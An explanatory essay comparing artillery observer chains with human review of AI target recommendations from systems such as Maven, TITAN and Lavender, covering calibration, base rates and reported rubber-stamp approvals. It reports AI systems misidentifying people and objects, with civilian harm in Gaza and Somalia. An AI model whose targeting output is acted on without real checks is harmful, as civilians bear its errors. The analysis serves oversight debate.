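# Artillery observer chains as a precedent for human review of AI targeting

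## How artillery separates seeing a target from firing on it

Most modern artillery uses indirect fire, which means the gun crew cannot see the target. An observer, usually a soldier well forward of the guns, sees the target, reports it and corrects the fire. A fire direction center (FDC) turns the observer's report into firing data, the direction and elevation for each gun. The gun crew, often many kilometres away, applies the data and fires, and may never learn what it hit.

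Armies have begun to put software at the start of chains like this one. An AI decision-support system finds, ranks or describes possible targets for a person to approve, and that person may see nothing of the target beyond what the software displays. Artillery looks like a natural precedent for this kind of review because gunners have acted on other people's sightings for more than a century. But in the classic artillery chain one person does see the target, so it is less clear what the precedent permits.

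### Why the guns moved out of sight

*RP8 Indirect Fire* (2020) compares a gunner who cannot see the target to a golfer whose view of the green is blocked by trees. Both need to know the exact direction and distance. For centuries field gunners could hit only what they saw. Siege and fortress gunners could aim at hidden targets by setting out a line of stakes or other markers between the gun and a spot from which somebody could see the target, but this method was clumsy and worked poorly once anything moved. The Russians did better at Sevastopol, in the Crimean War, where their signallers directed fortress guns onto British troops whom the gunners could not see.

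By the end of the nineteenth century, gunners had good reasons to hide. As guns gained range, a crew that could reach the enemy was also within the enemy's reach. Smokeless powder, introduced in the 1880s, removed the smoke that had partly screened a firing battery. It also made concealment worthwhile, because a white cloud no longer gave away the position of a battery behind a hill.

The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 persuaded most armies of the value of firing from hidden positions. At the battle of Sha-ho, the Japanese placed batteries on the far side of slopes and silenced Russian guns that stood in the open. The Russians also had modern quick-firing guns but struggled to hit batteries they could not see. The field telephone mattered too. RealClearHistory's *Enemy Location* (2018) describes spotters close to the enemy using it to send target details back to hidden guns.

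In 1905 the US Army adopted a standard method of aiming in which the crew sights on a fixed object it can see, called an aiming point, and turns the barrel away from it by an angle that someone else has worked out. By 1912 each American field battery had three telephones for relaying these instructions. In direct fire, each gunner had aimed at the target through his own sights. Under the new method he set his gun as instructed, and the forward observer, who had previously done little more than report enemy movements, told the crew how far off its shots were and how to correct them.

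Many officers disliked indirect fire because it was complicated, the telephone lines were unreliable, and infantrymen took heart from guns they could see beside them. British and French gunners kept direct fire as an option. The British Expeditionary Force went to France in August 1914 with a doctrine for indirect fire, but at Le Cateau, according to *British Artillery Fire Control*, it found that its guns were too close to the infantry they supported.

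In the First World War, the person who saw the target often also calculated the settings for the guns. *Maneuvering to Mass Fires* (Buckner, 2017), a US Army monograph, describes how a battery commander did this. He measured angles among the target, the guns and the aiming point to find the direction, range and difference in height. He then corrected for shell weight, powder batch and weather, and sent the settings to the battery.

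Under this arrangement, the commander both observed the target and calculated the firing data. He had to stay where he could communicate with his guns, so he could not go forward with the assaulting infantry, and shellfire cut the telephone wires. Indirect fire became the normal way of fighting in that war, but these limits left most artillery fire unobserved, Buckner notes, and a great deal of it fell on friendly troops. Much of it followed timetables fixed before the attack began.

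The American solution was to split the battery commander's job between observers with radios, who would go forward with the infantry, and a central team at battalion level, which would do the computing for all the batteries. Majors Carlos Brewer and Orlando Ward, successive heads of gunnery at the Army's artillery school, developed this central team, called the fire direction center (FDC), between 1929 and 1935. The War Department rejected the idea in 1939 but adopted it in 1941, after a demonstration for the Chief of Staff, General George Marshall, in which four battalions fired together on one target. A single observer could then direct a whole battalion's guns without knowing how to calculate a firing solution.

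Artillery separated seeing from firing in two steps, decades apart. First the gun crews could no longer see the target, and later the people who computed the firing data could not see it either. The observer remained after both changes, and the second made the observer's role larger.

### What each person in the chain sees and decides

The U.S. Army's *FM 6-30*, a manual on observed fire from the era of the AirLand Battle doctrine, calls the observer the "eyes" of the system, the fire direction center (FDC) its "brain" and the firing unit its "brawn". The U.S. Marine Corps' *Call for Indirect Fire*, a handout for new officers, uses the same labels.

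A mission begins when the observer detects something worth attacking and sends a call for fire, the standard request that gives the target's location, its description and how to engage it. The battalion fire direction center (FDC) decides which targets come first and which units fire. The battery FDC normally computes the gun settings and sends them to the guns as fire commands, and the crew fires. The observer watches where the rounds land, sends corrections if they miss, and reports the result.

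The corrections are needed partly because an observer who can see a target may not know exactly where it is. According to the U.S. Army manual, the average location error for an observer with only a map, compass and binoculars is about 500 metres, no better than in the Second World War. Laser range finders and position-locating equipment reduced the error considerably.

Somebody also has to check that the mission will not endanger friendly forces, aircraft or protected places. Soldiers call this clearance of fires. At company level, the work falls first to the fire support officer, an artillery lieutenant who advises the infantry or tank company's commander. This officer listens to every call for fire from the company's observers, but how much power goes with the listening depends on a choice made beforehand, and there are three options:

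- Under centralized control the observer must contact the fire support officer's headquarters for each call for fire, and the headquarters passes the request on or refers the observer to a suitable unit. This is the slowest arrangement and gives the most control.
- Under predesignated control the observer may call on one assigned unit directly and needs permission to use another.
- Under decentralized control the observer may call on any available unit. The officer still listens, but the request does not wait for an answer.

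The officer can set a different option for each observer, based on the observer's training. So even in the traditional chain, "an officer reviewed the request" could mean either that the mission waited for approval or only that someone was on the radio net and did not object.

The fire support officer works under the commander of the unit that the guns support. The commander decides much about when to fire before any target appears, for instance whether an observer should call for fire on a single vehicle or only on a platoon-sized formation. The manual's reason for assigning such tasks by name is that otherwise "everyone will tend to believe it is someone else's responsibility".

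The Army requires the fire support team, which includes the observer and acts near the start of the chain, to ensure that its choice of target and its tactics comply with the law of war. The manual's example of what to avoid is a battalion of 155 mm howitzers firing cluster-type shells into a heavily populated town to deal with one sniper, a mistake that a gun crew could not spot from its gun settings.

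Anyone in the chain who notices a danger can call "check firing", the artillery order to stop at once. The dangers each person can notice vary a good deal.

| Person | Sees | Knows | Decides | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | The target, and where rounds land | What is happening in front of the position; less about aircraft and other units | Whether to request fire, on what, and how to correct it | The mission, before or during firing |
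| Fire support officer | Usually a map and message traffic | The commander's plan, friendly positions, limits on fire | Under centralized control, whether and where a request goes forward | A request that conflicts with the plan or endangers friendly forces |
| FDC | Charts or screens | The reported location and description, the guns, ammunition and weather | How to attack, and the settings for each gun | The mission, by withholding fire commands |
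| Gun crew | Its own gun and sights | The settings, shell and fuze | Nothing about the target | Its own gun, if something is unsafe |

### Where AI enters the chain

*Fighting at Machine Speed* (Lieber Institute, 2026) gives the clearest account of AI in this setting. Its author, Megan Ezekannagha, is a field artillery captain in the Texas Army National Guard and a law student. The paper examines counterfire, which is fire against enemy artillery, often at a location that a radar has computed. It describes a chain of four links: a sensor detects a target, a fires cell validates it, a fire direction center (FDC) refines the firing solution, and the gun line shoots. In the older manuals, the first link was a soldier with binoculars.

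Speed is the reason for adding AI. Ezekannagha describes an enemy weapon 50 kilometres from an American rocket launcher. The rocket needs about a minute to arrive. Validating the detection, checking the airspace, getting approval and sending the order take another one to two minutes at best, and by then the enemy may have driven off. The launching side can do little about the rocket's flight time or how soon the enemy moves, so it has to save time in how people handle and pass on information.

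She discusses three American systems. The Maven Smart System merges data from many sensors, scores it and produces a ranked queue of targets, each with a partly completed file. TITAN, a ground station designed by Palantir, combines a radar detection with other intelligence to produce a structured recommendation. ASTARTE builds a live picture of contested airspace and warns firing units of conflicts. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describes it as a way for aircraft, missiles and artillery to share that airspace safely.

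These systems can be matched to the older roles fairly easily, though Ezekannagha does not make the comparison. Maven takes over part of the observer's work, finding and describing targets. TITAN does some of that too, along with some of the fires cell's cross-checking. ASTARTE helps with clearance of fires. None of the three replaces the gun crew.

These are decision-support systems. They produce target recommendations, which are possible targets put before a person for approval. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, selects and engages targets without further human action once it is activated. The US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch all use definitions along these lines. Some existing weapons meet this definition. Israel's Harpy NG, a loitering munition, can fly over an assigned area for up to nine hours and attack enemy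 radars that it detects there, with no operator involved after activation. Air-defence systems such as Iron Dome also meet the definition, and landmines arguably do too. A much narrower definition from the British Ministry of Defence required a machine to be capable of understanding higher-level intent, which excluded practically every existing weapon.

An autonomous weapon does the work of the artillery observer, the fire direction center and the gun crew in one device. People still choose the area, the time and the kind of target, much as a commander sets criteria for firing, but nobody judges the particular target before the attack. When AI is used only for decision support, a person is supposed to make that judgment.

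Only that approval separates the two categories, and it depends on both the software and how an army connects it. Maven lets operators validate its nominations, but it can also pass nominations to fire-control systems. Ezekannagha states that Maven's main purpose is to speed up the chain and that it is not an autonomous weapon. Still, people now do less of the work. In recent Army exercises, a unit using Maven with roughly 20 people matched the efficiency of the targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than two thousand.

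### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" is the usual name for what people want to preserve. The British NGO Article 36 made the phrase central to the debate with a series of papers from 2013 onwards, arguing that international law should require such control over individual attacks. Diplomats took up the phrase in Geneva, where the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons discuss autonomous weapons.

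The phrase "meaningful human control" appealed to governments partly because it let them continue the discussion. They could not agree on what makes a weapon autonomous, and it seemed easier to ask what people must still do. The phrase is also vague enough for governments with quite different aims to support it. In 2019 the governments endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but they have not agreed on what makes control meaningful. Broadly, the idea is that people must have enough knowledge, time and power to decide on an attack, and the proposed tests differ over how much is enough.

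Article 36 ruled out an arrangement in which a person presses a fire button when a computer gives the cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", because that person does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Read strictly, this would seem to apply to many people in existing armed forces who fire weapons based on someone else's information.

### Two readings of the precedent

On one reading, artillery shows that the person who approves or fires need not see the target. Armies have long fought lawfully this way. The gun crew relies on the fire direction centre, which relies on the observer, and no one thinks the crew acts wrongly by not walking forward to look. A person who reviews AI output is, on this reading, in the same position and may rely on the system, provided that the organisation as a whole takes proper care.

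The closest published support for this view concerns aircraft. In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 blog post written in a personal capacity, the researcher Merel Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a night of cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely harm to civilians and a recommended weapon. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already vetted the target. The pilot flies to within range and presses the release switch when the bomb's computer indicates, and satellite guidance then steers the bomb to the target. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence on it or analyse the law. On some short-notice missions, pilots may not know what type of target they are attacking.

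Ekelhof, whose research drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, concludes that control is "distributed" among the people who set objectives, develop targets, estimate harm and impose restrictions, and that it is a mistake to look for it in the moment when someone pulls a trigger. The first reading adds that a reviewer of AI recommendations may approve them unseen, which Ekelhof does not argue in the ICRC post. This added claim assumes that the people elsewhere in the chain are still doing their part.

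The opposite reading, inferred from the manuals rather than taken from any one author, is that a gun crew could acceptably fire without seeing the target because an identifiable observer had looked at it, had a duty to select only lawful targets, and kept watching as the shells landed. Everyone further back in the chain relied on what the observer saw. AI may remove this person. If software picks a vehicle out of satellite images and writes the description, the reviewer may be the first human to consider the vehicle. If the reviewer then relies on the display as a gun crew relies on its settings, nobody in the chain has looked at the target.

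Military history offers support for both readings. The first is supported by the unobserved barrages of the First World War and by counterfire at positions located by radar, where armies fired without any observer. The second is supported by the fact that the barrages killed many of the army's own men, and that officers spent the next two decades getting observers forward with the infantry. The F-16 case can also support either reading. The pilot could not see the target, but intelligence staff and lawyers had examined the compound beforehand, and whether that amounts to having an observer depends on what information they had.

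The two sides agree that the gun crew and the fire direction center (FDC) may trust the report they receive from the observer. They disagree about whether a person reviewing an AI recommendation is in the same position, or is more like the observer, who has to be able to vouch for the report.

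## Describing the target to people who cannot see it

The fire direction center (FDC) trusts the observer based on a very short message. Under FM 6-30, the U.S. Army's older manual on observed fire, a call for fire should be quick but clear enough for the FDC to write down without error, and radio traffic during missions is limited to what is urgent and essential. The observer therefore has to fit the observation into six fixed elements, sent in three short transmissions. The Army has since issued newer manuals, including *ATP 3-09.30 Observed Fires* (2017), and the U.S. Marine Corps teaches its new officers the same six elements in the same order.

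### The six elements

An invented mission shows what each element does. An observer on a hillside sees three trucks beside a farm track, about 2.8 kilometres to the north-east. About ten men in drab clothing are unloading long crates. A farmhouse with washing on the line stands 150 metres beyond the trucks, and a tractor went past a few minutes ago. The observer decides this is an enemy supply point and calls for fire.

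| Element | What the FDC learns | In the invented mission |
|---|---|---|
| Observer identification | Who is calling | The observer's call sign |
| Warning order | The type of mission and how the observer will give the location | Adjust fire, location by map grid |
| Target location | Where to plot the target | Grid 230 420 |
| Target description | What the target is, what it is doing, how many, how well protected | Three trucks and ten troops unloading supplies in the open |
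| Method of engagement | The ammunition and pattern of fire the observer wants, and whether friendly troops are close | Nothing, so the standard high-explosive shell |
| Method of fire and control | Who chooses the moment of firing, and whether the observer can see the target | Nothing, so the guns fire when ready |

On a radio net that the enemy might overhear, the FDC also challenges the observer with a code and treats any reply that takes longer than 20 seconds as suspect. This guards against impostors but does not catch an honest observer's mistakes.

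In the warning order, an observer who is unsure of the target's location announces "adjust fire", and one gun fires single rounds until they land close enough for the rest to join in. An observer who is sure of the location announces "fire for effect", and all the guns fire at once. The format has no equivalent term for an observer who is unsure what the target is.

Observers can express that kind of doubt only in the description, in their own words. The Marine Corps handout opens with a story from the Vietnam War in which a reconnaissance team finds an enemy base camp and gives its target as "voices in stream bed". From those words the FDC knows that the team has heard people but has not claimed to see them. Enemy soldiers come into view only after the shells begin to land, first fifteen and eventually more than two hundred.

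The observer describes the target mainly so that the FDC can choose ammunition. The Army manual lists what the description should contain: the kind of target, its activity, the number of elements, their protection, and size and shape where these matter. The farmhouse is not on that list. Friendly troops are the only thing near a target with their own place in the format. If they are within 600 metres of where mortar or artillery rounds will land, the observer adds "danger close" and the FDC takes extra precautions. There is no equivalent phrase for civilians. The likely reason, though the manual does not state it, is that the Army makes the fire support team responsible for choosing a lawful target, so the format is designed for use after somebody has settled whether the target is lawful.

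In the last element, "cannot observe" means that the observer cannot see the target, perhaps because of smoke or trees, but has reason to believe it is there and thinks it important enough to fire on without adjustment. This matters a good deal for the comparison with AI, because artillery allows fire at targets nobody can see but requires the observer to say so.

### From the hillside to the gun

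Suppose the guns stand at grid 170 340. The FDC plots both points and finds that the target lies 6 kilometres east and 8 kilometres north of them. The range is √(6² + 8²) = 10 kilometres. The direction is the angle whose tangent is 6/8, which is 36.9 degrees, or about 655 mils. (Gunners divide the circle into 6,400 mils because one mil spans roughly one metre at a distance of a thousand metres.) The FDC then uses tables and weather data to find the elevation, say 400 mils, and tells the gun crew which shell, fuze and propellant charge to use, which two angles to set, and how many rounds to fire.

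The observer's message leaves out the farmhouse, the washing and the tractor. It also leaves out the drab clothing and long crates that led the observer to believe the men were soldiers, and gives only the conclusion, "troops". The FDC's fire commands then omit the trucks and the troops. The commands reflect them only in the choice of fuze, since an FDC that reads "troops in the open" may well pick one that bursts in the air.

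The target description can gain details that the observer never reported. If the observer gives no size for the target, the battery's computer defaults to a circle with a radius of 100 metres and spreads the guns' aiming points across it. In the invented mission, the edge of that circle comes within 50 metres of the farmhouse.

The numbers also come to look better than they are. The Marine handout gives the rule that links angles to distances on the ground:

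W = (R / 1000) × M

Here W is the sideways distance in metres, R the range in metres and M the angle in mils. The observer's compass is accurate only to within 50 mils either way. At 2.8 kilometres that can put the target up to 140 metres to one side, before any mistake in judging the distance, which the handout calls harder to get right. This fits the 500-metre average error in the Army manual. A gun crew told to set 655 cannot see any of this uncertainty, and the figure looks very exact because a change of one mil moves a shell 10 metres sideways at a range of 10 kilometres.

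Before the first correction, the FDC replies with a "message to observer", which gives the unit that will fire, any change to what the observer asked for, the number of rounds and a target number. The observer then watches where the first round lands and corrects the aim. Artillery can work from such inaccurate locations because the person correcting the fire can see both the target and the burst. Correction does not fix a misidentified target, so an observer who has mistaken the trucks for something else will direct accurate fire onto the wrong trucks.

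### Consistent and still wrong

The FDC can catch a fair number of bad reports by noticing that two pieces of information conflict. A grid may fall in a lake, out of range or behind friendly lines. The description may not suit the ground, such as tanks in a marsh. A second observer may describe something different at the same place.

The trucks on the hillside might instead belong to a farmers' cooperative, the men might be labourers and the crates might hold irrigation pipe. An observer who made an honest mistake about them would send the same six elements, and the FDC would plot the same grid and calculate the same 655 mils. However carefully the FDC checked the message, it could not tell the two scenes apart from the message alone. It would need information from another source, such as a drone picture, another observer or a follow-up question to the first one.

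This is an inference from the format of the call for fire, not a criticism of it. The Army left the judgment to the person who could see the target and knew the context, which is sound as long as there is such a person.

### Counterfire, where perhaps nobody has looked

Artillery units dropped that condition for counterfire missions. A counterfire radar detects a shell in flight and uses its track to calculate where it was fired from and where it will land. A crew of five can operate the Q-53, the US Army's main counterfire radar. According to the U.S. Army's *Field Artillery Target Acquisition* (2015), the operators normally send the firing point to a counterfire section, which turns it into targeting data and passes it to a weapon under guidance the commander has already approved. If this is too slow, a unit can set up a "quickfire channel", which sends the radar's detections straight to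 a battery's computer. The manual requires controls to ensure that clearance of fires still happens.

People make more of the decisions in advance here. Before any shell is in the air, planners mark zones on the map where they know or suspect that enemy guns are, and a detection from one of these zones gets an immediate response. For a smaller radar, the Q-50, the manual also suggests averaging the corner points of the zone, aiming a waiting gun at the result and arranging clearance for the zone, all before anything has fired from there.

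In the first of her Lieber Institute articles, Ezekannagha writes that the Q-53's data show where a weapon fired from at one moment, but not what surrounds that place or whether the weapon is still there. An attack based on a raw detection may therefore fall in a restricted area, or on a field that the enemy has already left. She writes that these gaps directly affect whether an immediate attack is lawful.

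The radar sometimes reported a weapon where there was none. *AN/TPQ-53 (Q-53) Counterfire Radar Initial Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2015), from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes a test in which soldiers ran the radar for 500 hours in the Arizona desert while crews fired 1,542 projectiles. The Army's limit was one false target per 12 hours of operation. The radar produced 0.5 per 12 hours in its all-round mode and 0.7 in its normal 90-degree mode, but 6.6 in a mode meant for short ranges, where it once produced 23 in under two hours. When a false target appeared as a normal one, the operator could not tell it from a real one, which is the same problem as in the two hillside scenes, but with a machine at the start of the chain.

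The normal 90-degree mode had met the limit, but near an airfield it produced six false targets per 12 hours. DOT&E's *Q-53 Counterfire Target Acquisition Radar*, a shorter account of the same test, gives activity at the air station as the likely cause, but the full report finds the data insufficient to connect the false targets with aircraft. The U.S. Army's target acquisition manual, printed a month after the test, lists a false location rate of no more than one every six hours. A fires officer who relied on that figure in the short-range mode would have expected less than a third of the false targets that the testers counted.

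The test also shows how accuracy figures can mislead. The radar has to label each projectile as mortar, artillery or rocket, and its software defaults to "mortar" unless something suggests otherwise. It correctly labelled every mortar round fired singly, but it also often labelled single artillery shells and rockets as mortars. DOT&E warned that such errors could lead a commander to choose the wrong kind of counterfire. The radar also did badly at detecting mortars fired in volleys, possibly because several rounds close together looked like one large object, such as an aircraft, and the software then reported no target.

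These figures predate the Army's upgrade of the radar. DOT&E's *AN/TPQ-53*, written after further tests in 2021, reported better performance in early results but could not yet determine whether the upgraded version was effective in operations.

Counterfire is the best precedent for acting on a target that no person has seen, but a narrow one. A radar that tracks a real shell has detected enemy fire, so the source is a weapon, and Ezekannagha notes in her second Lieber Institute article that the law of war treats enemy artillery as a military objective by its nature. What remains doubtful is whether the weapon has moved and who lives nearby. Software that picks a truck out of a satellite image relies on the truck's appearance rather than on any hostile act, so it is also doubtful what the truck is. Ezekannagha does not draw this distinction, but it limits how far the radar precedent can justify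 acting on what such software identifies.

### What Maven and TITAN give the reviewer

The Maven Smart System and TITAN are partly meant to supply the context that the radar lacks. According to Ezekannagha's first Lieber Institute article, Maven's ranked queue of targets draws on commercial and military satellites among other sensors, and both machine-learning and rule-based programs score the targets. Staff use Maven for much more than firing weapons, and it contributes to counterfire mainly by helping them plan attacks on enemy guns before those guns fire.

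TITAN, which sits closer to the guns, draws on data from space, aircraft and ground sensors. Its recommendation for a Q-53 detection can include the location the radar computed, supporting intelligence, a confidence assessment and attack parameters. Without TITAN, a counterfire cell works mainly from the radar detection.

The most important step is fusion, which means deciding that several pieces of data concern the same object. Suppose the Q-53 radar computes a firing point at 10:02. A satellite image from 09:40 shows a large vehicle under trees 200 metres away, and another sensor has picked up a military radio somewhere in the same valley. If all three come from one rocket launcher, the case is much stronger than the radar detection alone. But if the vehicle is a timber lorry and the radio belongs to a unit across the river, three unrelated facts have been combined into one convincing target.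 Evidence can also be counted twice. If two intelligence reports both rest on the 09:40 image, a reviewer who sees only "two supporting reports" will treat them as independent.

A reviewer at such a screen may well have more information than any FDC had, but whether the reviewer is better placed depends on what the screen shows. The comparison below draws on the manuals and Ezekannagha's account.

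| | Observer's call for fire | Radar detection | AI target recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the location comes from | A person looking at the target | A calculation from the shell's path | One sensor or several combined |
| What identifies the target | The observer's judgment | The fact that it fired | A match to a learned or programmed pattern, perhaps with other intelligence |
| Surroundings | Seen by the observer, seldom sent | Absent | Available if a sensor covered them and the display includes them |
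| How doubt appears | "Adjust fire", "cannot observe", plain words | Hardly at all: a false target can look normal | A score or assessment |
| Who can look again | The observer, at once | Nobody, unless another sensor is free | Nobody, unless another sensor is free |

A reviewer who can open the original image, see when the satellite took it and look at what else is in the frame can do some of an observer's work. If the screen shows only a symbol, a label and a number, the reviewer can check that they agree with one another, as the fire direction center (FDC) did, but there may be no observer reporting the target.

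### What a confidence score means

The score is the easiest item on the screen to misread, so the first thing to find out is what it measures. A number that orders a queue may reflect how sure the software is, how valuable the target would be, how soon it might escape, or some mixture. A suspected launcher could be at the top because of its value, even if the identification is uncertain. Ezekannagha does not specify which of these factors go into Maven's score.

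Where the score does express certainty, it has a definite meaning only if somebody has checked it against results. A score of 0.9 is well calibrated if about nine in ten of the recommendations that carry it turn out to be correct. Machine-learning models are not automatically well calibrated, and a model that is well calibrated over desert may not be over forest, or against an enemy who has started using decoys. To check calibration in war, an army has to find out what it actually hit. Battle damage assessment is supposed to provide this information, but Ezekannagha observes that units often delay it or skip it. Maven is meant to make the assessment easier. Until units do it routinely, they will not have enough evidence to judge whether the scores are well calibrated.

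Accuracy figures have a different problem. They depend on how common real targets are. Suppose software examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are rocket launchers. It finds 18 of the 20, a detection rate of 90%, and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980, or 5%. The reviewer receives 67 recommendations, of which 18, or about 27%, are right. If half of the 1,000 vehicles were launchers, the same software with the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce 450 correct recommendations and 25 wrong ones, so about 95% would be right. A reviewer who learned to trust the software in the second area could be badly misled in the first.

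In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. The software has had more than two years to change, so the gap may have closed or reversed. Even when the figures were new, a reviewer could not have used them to work out how many recommendations in a given queue were false, since that depends on how often the software raises false alarms and on what is on the ground. Analysts who get 84% right are wrong about one time in six, so a person checking the software's output will also make mistakes.

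Even a perfectly calibrated score covers only what the software was built to assess. "Rocket launcher, 0.95" gives the probability that an object in an image taken at a certain time is a rocket launcher. It doesn't indicate whether the launcher has since driven off, whether it is a wreck, or whether a family is in the house next to it. The observer's call for fire also left out the family, but the observer knew about the house.

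### Asking the observer, asking the software

An FDC with doubts can radio the observer and ask for details that were not in the call for fire. The manuals' sample missions contain no such conversation, and the pressure to keep the net clear discourages it, but nothing in the call for fire rules it out. If the FDC in the invented mission asked why the observer thought the men were soldiers, the observer would cite drab clothing and long crates, which the FDC might consider weak evidence. The FDC could also ask about buildings and learn about the farmhouse. The observer could look again through the binoculars and notice that nobody was carrying a weapon.

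Observers can be tired, frightened or stubborn, and one who has already called for fire has a reason to defend the decision. The FDC also has to trust the observer's answer, because it cannot see the hillside.

A reviewer can question software in a limited sense, usefully asking about its inputs: which sensors contributed, when, and whether the supporting reports are independent. A well-designed system could provide this information better than a soldier under fire. It could also show the image itself, so that several people could examine the same evidence and argue about it, whereas an observer can only describe what they saw. If armies built the review around access to that evidence, the reviewer might be in a stronger position than the FDC was in the older chain.

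But asking a model why it chose a target does not produce a new observation. If no sensor recorded the far side of the house, the answer cannot reveal what is there. The model's written explanation comes from the same data as the identification, and it may read just as smoothly when the identification is wrong. To do what the observer does by raising the binoculars, somebody has to send a drone or find a newer image, and in counterfire there may be only a minute or two to do this.

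Ezekannagha's proposals imply that much of the questioning has to happen before the mission. In her second Lieber Institute article, she argues that commanders cannot assess information in good faith, as the law of war requires, unless they are familiar with how these systems work. She wants units to check the inputs on a schedule, including target databases, assumptions about the environment and the commander's own guidance. She also wants operators trained to recognise signs that an input is flawed or incomplete, and to correct or flag it.

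The case for scheduled checks is stronger for a shared database than for an observer. An observer who cannot tell an army lorry from a farm lorry spoils the missions they call in, and the unit can retrain or replace them. A wrong entry in a shared database can affect every recommendation that draws on it. Reviewers, each looking at one target at a time, will see files that agree with one another because they all contain the same mistake.

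## Approving the target: how review becomes a formality

A call for fire is a request. Unless the commander has arranged otherwise beforehand, someone has to approve it before the guns fire, and the main check is clearance of fires. Human approval of an AI target recommendation comes at the same stage, but it should not be treated as the same kind of check, because armies designed clearance to establish whether a mission is safe and permitted, and left it to the observer to determine what the target is.

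### What clearance of fires covers

Fire support staff clear a mission by checking the target's location and the shells' path against what they know about the ground and the air. For the trucks in the invented mission, they look up which unit is responsible for that ground. If it is a neighbouring unit, that unit has to agree, since it knows best where its own patrols are. The staff also have to consider aircraft, because a shell fired 10 kilometres at that elevation climbs to roughly a kilometre. Ezekannagha points out in her first Lieber Institute article that they must consult the other users of the airspace, and that a conflict may delay or change the mission.

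Nobody could work all this out from scratch for each mission, so staff settle many of the questions in advance by drawing fire support coordination measures on the map. Artillery can fire at targets beyond a coordinated fire line, for instance, without asking the headquarters that drew it. A no-fire area, perhaps around a refugee camp, forbids fire unless the headquarters that set it up agrees or troops have to defend themselves against an enemy inside it. Staff also keep a no-strike list of places that the law or the rules of engagement protect, and a restricted target list of lawful targets that carry conditions, such as a bridge that only a senior commander may order destroyed.

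A mission is "pre-cleared" if the measures on the map already allow it, and only missions those measures do not cover need a message asking for clearance. Redmond (2025) describes two arrangements for pre-cleared missions in *Centralized vs. Decentralized Fires in the Brigade Combat Team*, drawing on trainers with a combined 70 rotations at the U.S. Army's National Training Center. One is the quickfire channel from a Q-53 radar to a battery, and the other gives cavalry scouts the same direct link.

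The staff who give clearance take the observer's location and description of the target on trust. If the location is wrong, the check can fail because they clear the wrong piece of ground. An observer using map and compass is off by 500 metres on average, so trucks reported safely outside a no-fire area may actually be inside it.

A wrong identification passes review even more easily, because the checks on boundaries, aircraft and no-fire areas give the same result whether the trucks belong to an army or a farmers' cooperative. A place is protected only if somebody has entered it on the lists, and a single farmhouse is unlikely to be there.

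Software can probably do much of this map-checking better than a tired lieutenant, and ASTARTE is an attempt to automate the airspace part. The danger, inferred from how clearance works, is that an officer used to clearing missions will treat an AI target recommendation the same way, comparing the grid with the restrictions and approving it if there is no conflict. That check was enough when an observer had already identified the target, but an AI may recommend a target that no observer has identified.

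### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known account of approval in AI targeting comes from Gaza. The Israeli military used a system called the Gospel to propose buildings as targets, and another, Lavender, to mark people as suspected members of armed groups. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender's use early in the war. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) repeats the two figures that became famous: Lavender at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets, and an officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target he or she reviewed, dozens of times a day, and adding no value "apart from being a stamp of approval".

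According to +972, reviewers used those seconds mainly to check that the target was a man, because they reasoned that the armed groups had no women in their ranks. The officers also said that Lavender was wrong about one time in ten. That figure came from a manual check of several hundred names, after which the army approved the system for wide use. If the rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake, though not everyone on the list was attacked.

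Checking a target's sex would catch very few of these mistakes, and spending two minutes on the check would not catch more. The officers said the people Lavender wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, men who shared a militant's name, and people using a militant's old phone. The check is close to a pure case of nominal review, meaning review that approves wrong recommendations about as readily as right ones.

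The Israeli military rejected the account. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that the military used no AI system to identify militants. It also said that analysts had to independently examine each target against international law and the military's own directives. The testimony of six anonymous officers can't establish how common 20-second approvals were. That would take records of what reviewers opened and for how long. Still, an army can have both the rule the military described and the habit of approving targets in seconds that the officers described.

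In February 2025, the Associated Press published an Israeli intelligence officer's account of a review that worked. The only incriminating evidence in several people's files was a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals", which was an exam list naming at least 1,000 school students. The officer caught the mistake, but a reviewer who checked only that each file described a man would have approved the male students.

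### Maven in Somalia

Less is known about how individual reviewers use Maven. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a book on the project by the journalist Katrina Manson, in which one officer describes agreeing with the software in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." There could be many targets to review. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find Russian targets for the Ukrainians, and on its busiest day it sent them 267.

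*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) instead examines what happened to civilians in Somalia after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, published the study in November 2026 jointly with The Intercept, which ran it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The data come from Airwars' archive, which according to The Intercept (2020) combines U.S. military statements with news reports, social media posts and internal documents that journalists obtained. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results. The deaths per strike in the table are the study's death counts divided by its strike counts.

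| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged U.S. strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. If strikes had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 of them would have killed about 60. The minimum count was 79, so strikes also became about a third deadlier for civilians.

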